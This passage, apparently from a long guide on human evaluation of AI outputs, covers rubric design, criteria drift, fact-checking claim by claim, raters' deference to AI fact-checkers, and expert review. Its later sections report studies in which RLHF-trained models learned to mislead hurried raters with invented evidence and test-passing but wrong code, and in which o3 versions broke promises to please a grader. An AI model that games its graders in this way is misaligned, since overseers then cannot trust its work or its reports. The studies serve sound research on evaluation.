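The definition must also specify how these conditions combine. A simple average would give a polished answer with useless steps three quarters of the marks. It makes more sense to give an answer 0 if its steps don't work, and otherwise one point for the working steps and one for each other condition it meets. These rules are still part of the definition, so the company's support staff and customers can argue about them without knowing anything about rating protocols. Wallach and colleagues see this as a main advantage of keeping the definition separate from the instrument.

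The company next designs the instrument. Technicians could run the steps on a test computer, while ordinary customers judge whether the steps are easy to follow. Technicians would be poor judges of clarity because they already know what the steps mean. The guidelines need examples and counterexamples, and a pilot should show where raters misread them. The company then applies the instrument to a random sample of real customer questions, because questions its engineers made up might be clearer.

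Splitting helpfulness in this way also shows why it is hard to judge. Raters can't tell from the text alone whether the steps work, but they can find out by running them. Clarity depends on who the rater is. A single score for helpfulness would have mixed the two, and the company would have learned very little from low agreement on it.

Before anyone relies on the scores, Wallach and colleagues recommend examining their validity from seven angles. For the software assistant, these lead to the following questions.

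| Type of validity | Question for the software assistant |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the scores look reasonable to support staff? |
| Content | Does the definition leave out something essential, such as saying that a problem has no solution? |
| Convergent | Do the scores resemble those from another measure of helpfulness that has already proved sound? |
| Discriminant | Do the scores differ enough from measures of politeness or length? |
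| Hypothesis | Do the scores confirm what the company already knows, for example that its answers about old versions are worse? |
| Predictive | Do customers who received high-scoring answers contact support less often in the following week? |
| Consequential | What would happen if the company acted on the scores? |

The last question is easy to neglect. The definition counts an answer as helpful if the customer needs no further help, so a model trained on these scores might stop telling customers to call the support line, even when they should. Better raters or higher agreement would not fix this, because the fault would be in the definition.

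### Criteria drift

Defining a criterion carefully only helps so much, because people often don't know what they want from an answer until they have seen some. They need criteria to grade outputs, but grading leads them to change those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. One of their participants said of the hashtag rule, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

The drift took two forms. Some participants added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and some also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output whose list included an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed the drift and tried to stay consistent with earlier grades, twice giving a bad grade to an output that didn't seem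 bad.

Drift can improve a rubric or corrupt it, and the proper-noun example could be either. The original rule may have been too strict, or the participants may have got used to the model's mistakes. Szymanski and colleagues collected criteria before and after people saw the outputs, and found signs of both improvement and corruption. A dietitian who read an answer recommending the paleo diet and carb cycling added a rule against them, as one would hope an expert would. But experts also added criteria about features that the outputs happened to have. They wrote no criteria about visual formatting before seeing any outputs, but afterwards the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 each and the mathematics educators 1.8. The dietitians' average number of criteria about asking follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Formatting may well matter to readers, but a rubric based on one model's answers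 will tend to favour that model.

People also adjust their judgements to fit a tool. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, studied 15 practitioners who wrote criteria for a model judge, a language model that scores the outputs of other models, and compared its verdicts with their own. The practitioners made their criteria more specific or more general, but some also changed their own judgements. Agreement between a person and a model judge can rise because the person changed their judgement, so it is better to record people's scores before they see the model's.

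Since some drift is useful, the evaluator should let it happen in a pilot that uses outputs from every model under test. One of Shankar's participants thought everyone should review at least 20 examples first. The evaluator then finalizes the rubric and either discards the pilot scores or has raters redo them. In the main evaluation, the evaluator should present answers from different models in random order, so that any remaining drift affects all the models about equally.

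Having the rater score the first 20 answers again at the end of the session shows whether drift has continued. If 8 of the 20 scores change, 4 upwards and 4 downwards, the rater is inconsistent but shows no clear trend. If all 8 fall, the rater has probably become stricter, because 8 random changes would all go in the same direction only once in 128 times.

### Splitting the variance of the scores

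When several raters score the same answers, their scores give some evidence about why a criterion is hard to judge. The pilot described earlier produces such data, because ten raters all score the same 20 unaltered answers. To illustrate the calculation with a smaller, invented example, suppose three raters score four answers for depth on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Mean |
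|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Answer 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Answer 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Answer 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The scores differ for three reasons. Some answers are better than others in the raters' eyes, some raters are more generous than others, and a residual part fits neither pattern. In symbols, the score that rater *j* gives to answer *i* is

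*X*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *μ* is the overall mean, *a* the effect of the answer, *r* the effect of the rater and *e* the residual. Rater A, for example, would be expected to give answer 1 a score of 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. The actual score is 9, so the residual is 1.

The squared residuals in the table add up to 8. Dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives a residual variance of 1.33. The answer means differ from the overall mean of 5 by 2, 1, −1 and −2. The squares of these differences add up to 10, and multiplying by three raters and dividing by 4 − 1 gives a mean square of 10. The residuals make the answer means differ even when the answers are equally good, so removing their contribution gives an answer variance of (10 − 1.33) / 3 = 2.89. The same steps for raters give a mean square of 4 and a variance of (4 − 1.33) / 4 = 0.67. The answers account for about 59% of the total variance,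 the raters for 14% and the residual for 27%. With so few scores these shares are very uncertain, and even 20 answers give only a rough estimate.

Different causes of difficulty tend to leave different patterns. The shares below are also invented.

| Criterion | Answers | Raters | Residual | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 70% | 5% | 25% | Raters see similar differences between answers |
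| Tone | 25% | 50% | 25% | Some raters are much stricter than others |
| Depth | 20% | 10% | 70% | Raters disagree about which answers are deep, or score erratically |
| Factual accuracy | 75% | 5% | 20% | Raters agree, for good or bad reasons |

A large rater share, as for tone, usually means that the rubric doesn't define how good an answer must be to earn each grade. Worked examples of each grade should help. Differences in strictness have little effect on a ranking if every rater scores the same number of answers from each model, because a strict rater then lowers all the models' scores equally. They matter much more if the evaluator wants to know whether a model meets a fixed standard.

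The large residual for depth could come from noise or from stable differences between raters, and having the same raters score the same answers again mostly separates the two. If each score contains noise with variance *s*², the difference between a rater's two scores for one answer has variance 2*s*², so half the mean squared difference estimates the noise. Suppose the total variance for depth is 1, of which 0.70 is residual, and the mean squared difference is 0.30. Noise then accounts for 0.15, and the other 0.55 comes from stable differences in which answers each rater prefers. This means each rater has a consistent idea of depth, but the ideas differ between raters. If the mean squared difference were 1.20 instead, noise would account for 0.60, and the raters would more likely be guessing, hurrying or using a rule too vague to apply consistently.

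As the row for factual accuracy shows, a high share of variance for answers, like high agreement, can come from raters who all reward length or have the same misconception. Splitting the variance can help to identify undefined criteria, differing standards and careless scoring. It can't show whether raters lack evidence, lack skill or rely on the same surface features, so the evaluator still needs planted errors and edited copies. The shares also mean little when nearly every answer gets the top grade, because there is hardly any variance to split.

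### Why important criteria might be harder to judge

The POLLUX annotators had the impression that the most important criteria are often the hardest to judge. Their survey only weakly supports this, but there are reasons to think it might be true.

One explanation is that the consequences of an answer lie outside the text. If someone takes the dose that an answer recommends, what happens next depends on facts about the drug and the patient that aren't on the page. This explains fairly well why factual accuracy and usefulness are hard to judge, but not why POLLUX raters disagreed so much about dialogue in fiction, where everything they had to judge was in the text.

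Training may also remove visible faults first. Saphra and colleagues observe that the remaining errors become subtler as models improve, which machine translation researchers had already noticed in the 2000s. Suppose two faults each occur in 20 of every 100 answers. Raters catch 90% of the cases of one and 30% of the other, and each round of training on their ratings removes the share they catch. After three rounds, the visible fault remains in 20 × 0.1³ = 0.02 of every 100 answers, or one in 5,000, while the hidden fault remains in 20 × 0.7³, or about 7 of every 100. Real training is less regular, but the direction seems plausible. Raters would then call the hidden fault more important because they no longer see the visible one, even if the two were equally harmful.

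Comparing answers from older and newer models can test this explanation. Experts first find the factual errors in both sets, and ordinary raters then score the answers. If the raters catch a smaller share of the errors in the newer answers, the errors have become harder to see. If they catch the same share, training has probably not selected for hidden errors.

The link between importance and difficulty could also come from how people answer surveys. Raters who have struggled with a criterion may conclude that it matters, and raters who consider a criterion important may take more care over it and so notice more difficulties. Both are possible in POLLUX because the same annotators answered both questions. Breadth may also make a criterion both important and hard to judge. Usefulness, for example, is important almost by definition because it includes much of what people want from an answer,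 and it is hard to judge because raters must weigh all those things against each other.

The consequences of an answer and the effects of training seem to better explain why factual errors are hard to judge, while breadth seems to better explain why usefulness and overall quality are. None of these explanations implies that important criteria must be hard to judge. If a user writes that his father has crushing chest pain and can't breathe, and the answer advises seeing a doctor on Monday, the failure could be fatal, but almost any adult would spot it. Other criteria are hard to judge but usually unimportant. Shankar and colleagues mention word count, which people judge badly but a line of code can measure accurately.

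An evaluator should therefore estimate separately how much harm a fault would do and how often raters would miss it. The chest pain answer is dangerous but easy to recognise, so a second or third rater would add little. If such failures are rare, the money is better spent on having one rater read many more answers.

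## Judging factual accuracy

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared crowdworkers' judgements of factual accuracy with their own more careful checks. The crowdworkers missed most of the errors, even though their instructions told them to look things up, and they missed more when an answer sounded confident.

### An experiment with ten error types

The researchers first asked what a single overall score measures. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text yes or no for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting outside a chatbot's role, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresentation of the request, and self-contradiction. A separate group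 gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important.

A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusal lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentation of the request lowered it much less. It seems more likely that raters often didn't notice the errors than that they cared little about accuracy. The small estimated effect may also be partly an artefact, because a regression understates the effect of anything raters mark unreliably.

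Agreement between raters, measured with AC1, was highest for refusal (0.94) and lowest for factual errors (0.64). Hosking and colleagues call this agreement good, but two raters who each flagged about 16% of answers at random would also reach 0.64.

The researchers also showed raters some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions said to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. A poor general impression had apparently affected their ratings on the separate criteria, which psychologists call a halo effect.

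To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues gave models a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked the errors as before, and the researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, that had a factual error.

| Tone of the answers | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
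|---|---|---|
| Usual | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers caught at most about a fifth of the faulty answers in the usual tone, fewer than a tenth of the assertive ones, and 57% of the cautious ones. These figures assume that every error they flagged was real. Complex language did not have a similar effect on how many they caught.

The figures in the right-hand column are rough. The "expert" labels came from the paper's authors, who were testing their own hypothesis and acknowledge that the labels are not strictly unbiased. They checked about 60 answers in each style, so 24.6% and 12.5% probably represent 14 and 6 faulty answers, and that difference could be due to chance. The gap between the two columns for the usual and assertive tones is much too large to be due to chance. The models, which included Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, are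 also very old.

Raters could search online, and the instructions recommended Wikipedia and Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking both answers for every type of error on the list. Few people could verify many facts in that time.

### What later experiments add

Later work supports the finding that signs of confidence affect judgements of accuracy. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, such as one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the correct answers 3.78 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. Some participants also saw a sign of the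 chatbot's confidence, such as a label under the answer. They rated accuracy at 3.77 when the sign showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence, so the sign affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. These were ordinary users looking at a screenshot, and raters told to check the answers would probably do better.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that responding to tone isn't always a bias. When the researchers hedged all of a model's wrong statements and none of its correct ones, people's acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. When the model placed the hedges, 69% of them were on errors. The rest were on correct statements, and acceptance of these fell from 87% to 49%. Users can therefore reasonably pay attention to tone if the model hedges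 in the right places, but raters shouldn't, because the evaluation is meant to test whether the model's confidence is justified.

In the experiments of Hosking and colleagues, answers that sounded more assertive tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68). Training on such scores may make models more assertive, which may in turn lead raters to miss more of their errors. The researchers saw signs of this in Llama 2, but the models they compared also differed in other ways, and they call the evidence preliminary.

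Raters also miss errors because they are asked for one verdict on a whole text. Researchers usually call a summary faithful only if the source document supports every sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply this rule. They had five language models label each sentence of each summary as 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported), then compared people's verdicts with the minimum and the mean of each summary's labels. The minimum follows the strict rule, since one unsupported sentence makes it 0, while the mean gives credit for the supported sentences. People's verdicts correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models in two of the four collections of summaries, and for three of the five models in the other two.

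The manual review is easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues looked at summaries that raters had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentences. An annotator checked 78 of these sentences against the source and confirmed 61 as errors. The raters had the source documents, so lack of evidence can't explain why they missed these errors.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people accept a summary when most of it is right. But raters who apply the strict rule and overlook many errors would produce a similar pattern, since they are more likely to notice at least one error when there are several. Either way, having raters check each statement separately should help. Long tasks also make inattention more likely. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check meant to be easy, even though the researchers had screened them and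 offered a bonus for passing.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The method of checking single claims developed from work on attribution. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) proposed asking whether an identified source supports a statement. This is easier to settle than whether the statement is true, because two raters can look at the same passage. *FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to long answers. It splits an answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and calculates

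*f* = *S* / *N*,

where *N* is the number of atomic facts and *S* the number that a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports. A model's score is the mean of *f* over the prompts it answers.

Evaluators who want to use this method with human raters can follow five steps.

**An answer should be split into claims** that each make sense on their own, so "she won it twice" becomes "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize twice". All raters should work from the same list because, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out, the score depends on how many claims the answer is split into. An answer with nine true claims and one false one scores 0.90. If someone splits the false claim into three false ones, the same answer scores 9/12, or 0.75. Software can do most of the splitting. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a language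 model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer, and 13 needed more context.

Evaluators should set aside statements that nobody can check. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example "Tesla is very successful" and contrasts it with a claim about Tesla's revenue in a particular quarter. Evaluators should still count the statements they set aside, because otherwise a model could improve its score by being vague.

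Raters should find a source for each claim, and the protocol should specify which sources are acceptable and which takes priority when they conflict. Raters should look for evidence against the claim as well as for it, and record the passage they relied on so that a colleague can check it.

**Raters should mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not found.** A claim marked "not found" may still be true, since the rater may have searched badly or the fact may be obscure. But if an answer cites a court case that no legal database contains, the model has probably invented it. Other schemes use more categories. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model labels claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only supported claims count in the answer's favour.

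The simplest accuracy score is the share of claims that sources support, but the evaluator should also report the share that sources contradict and the share not found in them, because a model that invents untraceable facts needs different corrections from one that contradicts reference works.

### A worked example with 20 claims

Suppose a user asks how to take paracetamol for a fever, and answer A contains 24 statements. Four are too vague to check, such as "paracetamol is a great all-rounder", which leaves 20 claims. Raters find support for 17 and no source for two. The remaining claim is that adults can take two 500 mg tablets as long as they wait an hour between doses. The usual minimum is four hours, and someone who followed this advice for a day could seriously damage their liver.

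Answer B to the same question also has 20 claims. It gives the correct interval but says Tylenol went on sale in 1965 instead of 1955.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 17 | 16 |
| Not found | 2 | 3 |
| Contradicted | 1 (time between doses) | 1 (year of launch) |
| Score | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The dangerous answer gets the higher score because the method gives every atomic fact the same weight, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, states explicitly. The dangerous claim lowers answer A's score by only 0.05, and padding would shrink that penalty further. If the model added 20 true but unimportant claims about the drug's history, answer A would score 37/40, or about 0.93.

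Averaging over many answers hides serious errors in the same way. Suppose one model makes one trivial mistake in each of 100 answers, while another makes one dangerous mistake in ten of its 100 answers and none in the rest. If each answer contains 20 claims and all the other claims are supported, the first model averages 0.95 and the second 0.995.

One remedy is to record how serious each error is. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, describes a system called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which professional translators mark the place, type and severity of each error. An evaluator of medical answers might assign 25 penalty points to an error that could injure someone, 5 to one that would mislead the user about something important and 1 to a trivial one. Answer A would then get 25 points and answer B only 1. The exact weights are arbitrary, so it is safer to also report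 the share of answers with at least one grave error, which doesn't depend on them.

A stricter alternative is to fail any answer that contains an error, but this gives a wrong year the same penalty as a wrong drug dose. It also penalizes longer answers. If each claim has an independent 99% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims has an 82% chance of containing no errors. At 95% per claim, the chance falls to 36%.

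The larger problem with checking claims is the time it takes. In an experiment reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers who were given passages from Wikipedia took an average of 2.5 minutes to judge one claim. The claims were deliberately hard, but at that rate 20 claims would take about 50 minutes. Checking a random five of the 20 would still give a fair estimate of average accuracy, but if each answer contained one dangerous claim, the check would miss it in three answers out of four.

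Sorting the claims first makes more sense. Someone who knows the subject marks those that could do harm if they were false, and raters check all of these and a sample of the rest. If four of answer A's 20 claims are risky, raters could check those and four of the other 16. They would then make eight checks instead of 20 and be certain to check the wrong dose. To estimate the ordinary score, the evaluator counts each of the four sampled claims four times.

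### What a list of claims can miss

*FActScore* measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, but not recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes. A model can therefore raise its score by saying less, or by refusing difficult prompts, since the average excludes refusals. The cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment may have benefited from this because they tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

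To catch omissions, an expert can list what a good answer must contain before seeing any outputs. For the question about paracetamol, the list might include the maximum daily dose and the warning that many cold remedies also contain the drug. If an answer makes five claims, all true, but covers only three of eight necessary points, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.38. The evaluator should report both numbers, because averaging them would again hide a missing warning.

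Sources also go out of date. One claim that Si and colleagues used was that Neptune has more than 13 moons, and the model's explanation put the number of known moons at 14. This was correct in 2023, but astronomers announced two more in 2024. A rater who checks a stored answer today might mark "14 known moons" as contradicted, while another who finds an old page might mark it as supported. The protocol should therefore set the date on which claims must be true. If the evaluation is about what users are told now, this should be the date of the answer. Raters should also record the date of each source and not accept old pages for facts that change often, such as prices, laws and office holders.

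Some answers mislead even though every claim in them is true. Suppose an answer says, "The town installed speed cameras in March. Over the next year, accidents fell by 30%." Both sentences are correct, but accidents also fell by 30% in neighbouring towns without cameras. If the answer had said that accidents fell *because of* the cameras, the person splitting it into claims should have kept the causal link as a separate claim. The guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* require this for causes, comparisons, conditions, the order of events and who said what.

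When an answer implies a link without stating it, the link won't appear on a list of the answer's claims. Raters can catch it if they return to the whole answer after checking the claims, write down in one sentence what an ordinary reader would conclude from it, and check that sentence too. They will disagree more about this than about single claims, since they have to guess how other people would read the answer. It is better to report this result separately from the score for the claims.

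### AI help for fact-checkers

Since searching takes so long, AI could do some of it, but raters may adopt the AI's verdict instead of checking it. Si and colleagues gave 80 crowdworkers different kinds of help with 20 claims each. The workers were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with passages from Wikipedia, and 74% with an explanation by ChatGPT that included a verdict. The explanations also cut the time from 2.5 minutes to one.

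The averages include cases in which ChatGPT was wrong. In those cases, people who read its explanation were accurate 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had the passages and 49% for people with no help. Overall, the explanations were right 78% of the time, and people who read them did slightly worse than if they had copied the verdict. Showing people arguments for both sides made them less likely to accept wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate than people who had only the passages.

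Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied the same problem at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from real answers by the Gemini model. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference labels. An AI fact-checker that could search the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and crowdworkers without help judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of the crowdworkers was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

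The researchers then tested nine kinds of help on sentences like these. Each group of raters saw a different selection from the AI's work, which included its search results, quotations from web pages, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
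| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row. The paper also gives the accuracy without help as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the breakdown. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were very accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score, but no reasoning, also led to significantly more mistakes when the AI was wrong. Showing search results and quotations improved accuracy when the AI was right and didn't reduce it when the AI was wrong. Search results alone made almost no difference, so the improvement probably came from the selection of quotations.

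The benefit of the quotations is less certain than the table suggests, because a p-value of 0.023 is modest evidence when nine kinds of help are compared with the same baseline. Raters also still deferred to wrong verdicts, even though the researchers gave them a bonus for accuracy.

Jain and colleagues got their best result by accepting the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and using a majority vote of people with quotations for the rest. This raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. But some of the people with quotations had taken part in the earlier experiments, so practice may explain part of the difference. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to make the result look slightly better than it would on new sentences.

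With practice, the accuracy of unaided raters on the whole set rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round. By then, quotations no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than having no help. Help that works for new raters may therefore stop working after a few weeks.

Where the evidence appears also matters. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to accept an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. They could open two evidence documents on the same screen, and 64% opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that supplied only links, at most 28% of people clicked on them. Participants who also got an explanation in words opened all the documents less often. With or without an explanation, people still accepted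 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts. The experiment had no group without documents, so it can't show how much the documents helped.

Explanations can also make raters more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy on a difficult task rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw an AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence, but accuracy was about the same, at 48.8%. A rater's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which judgements need a second check.

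AI can also suggest errors for people to confirm or reject. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) used this method to improve an existing collection of summaries in which people had marked errors. A language model flagged anything that might be wrong, and annotators removed the false alarms. The number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of 500 summaries that people had labelled as consistent with their source turned out to contain at least one error. This method seems useful when raters overlook errors that they would recognise if someone pointed them out. It works less well for errors that take outside knowledge to identify, because raters may not be able to tell a real error from a false alarm.

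These results favour giving human raters an assistant that finds sources and quotes them next to each claim but doesn't show its verdict. If the evaluator also wants to use the verdict, raters should record their own mark before seeing it. The evaluator can measure deference to the AI by including some claims for which its verdict is known to be wrong, and comparing raters who see the verdict with raters who don't. Suppose raters who don't see the verdict judge 60% of these claims correctly, and raters who do see it only 45%. The verdict then makes raters less accurate on the claims where human judgement is most needed, even if their average accuracy across all claims has gone up. As the AI improves, a random sample will contain fewer such claims, so the evaluator will have to collect them deliberately.

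## Judging expert work that raters cannot check themselves

Checking claims one by one works when a source can settle each claim. But raters can't look up whether a new program handles every input, whether a treatment plan suits a patient with several illnesses, or whether a proposed experiment will produce new knowledge. To judge work like this, someone has to follow the reasoning, which can take nearly as much skill and time as doing the work.

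### When checking is cheap

Checking an answer takes much less work than producing it when the answer itself contains the evidence that it is good. Suppose a model draws up an exam timetable for a school of 300 pupils. A person may need days to find a timetable in which no pupil has two exams at once, but a short program can check in a second that the model's timetable meets this condition. If the model also claims that no shorter timetable exists, the timetable is no evidence for that, and a checker would have to search for a shorter one. Good tests also make code quick to check, and proof checkers do this for mathematics, once someone has prepared them.

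Omissions take a lot of work to find, because the checker has to work out what a complete answer would contain. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial AI review tools, which together found 93. The other seven were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers weren't part of the test, but they probably have the same difficulty.

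Long reasoning is also hard to check quickly. One wrong step can invalidate a 40-step calculation, and a rater who checks 20 steps at random will miss that step half the time.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time and money it takes to have experts check a model's work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned their own work into tasks, and other experts compared the models' results with a professional's. On 220 of the tasks, doing the work took a person an average of 404 minutes and cost $361 in wages, while assessing a model's result took 109 minutes and cost $86, about a quarter as much.

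Even a quarter uses up most of what a fast model saves. Let *M* be the time the model takes, *R* the time to review its result, *H* the time a person needs to do the task, and *w* the chance that the result is good enough. A professional who tries the model once, and does the task personally if the result fails, spends on average

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and experts preferred its result to the professional's 39% of the time. If a person spends 109 minutes checking each result and 404 minutes redoing the task in the other 61% of cases, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. A model 90 times as fast as a person therefore saves only 11% of the person's time, which gives both users and evaluators a strong incentive to check less carefully.

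### Training on the approval of hurried raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with two small models in which raters had too little time to check the output. The tasks had known answers, so the researchers could tell when raters were wrong. In the reading task, 35 freelancers saw a question about a long text, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to choose the correct answer. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

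The raters judged the model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, without knowing which were which. The table shows how often they approved a wrong output on questions the model got wrong both times.

| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, signal learned from public votes on chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, signal learned from judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
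| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised overall approval of the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. In one version of the reading task, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance.

The raters' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Afterwards they were more consistent, and the invented evidence in them was more convincing. Wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote before training, but afterwards some passed all three to five of the rater's tests. The programs also became harder to read, so raters had to rely more on those tests. Raters were no lazier with the programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared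 with 540).

The programming result follows partly from the design. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, and it unsurprisingly learned to pass simple tests. The reading result based on public votes is stronger evidence, because developers do use such votes. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed signal was the cause. But the models had only 7 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also didn't vary the time limits, so the experiment can't show how much extra checking time would have helped.

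More recent work suggests that a model can learn to aim at whatever its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, teaching one copy that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and teaching the other the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a coding task.

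The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely, on average, to side with the grader as training went on.

The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, a publicly released OpenAI model. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 33 percentage points, and a copy trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points. The graders in the documents were automated, so the experiments don't show that models try to please human raters. They still matter for judging expert work, because a model that aims at approval behaves differently from one that aims at correct work only where the grader can't see the faults. If raters can check the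 layout of a financial model but not its assumptions, a high score for layout is weak evidence that the assumptions are sound.

### How far experts agree

Experts with enough time often disagree too. In GDPval, two experts who compared the same pair of results agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when one of them called a tie. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues don't correct these figures for chance. Two graders who each picked the professional's work at random 80% of the time would agree 68% of the time.

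The researchers also had other experts recheck only the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The new experts thought GPT-5's work was better in 23% of these ratings, bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and usable but weaker than the professional's in most of the rest. Rechecking is a good idea, but an expert who overlooks a serious error is likely to record a win, so evaluators who can recheck only the wins or the losses should probably choose the wins.

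Experts agree even less about research plans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a model write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each proposal. The researchers first scored alone, spending about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% after, about as often as if they had guessed.

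Agreement was higher, at 68%, when the researcher whose judgement was being tested felt strongly confident after the discussion. When the researcher felt strongly confident before it, agreement was 59%. These figures come from only 65 and 76 comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance and is weak evidence that discussion helps.

To build their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time, but that figure applies only to these clearest cases. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Nobody carried out the proposed studies to see which were worth doing, so the benchmark measures how well a model predicts researchers' opinions,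 which may be wrong.

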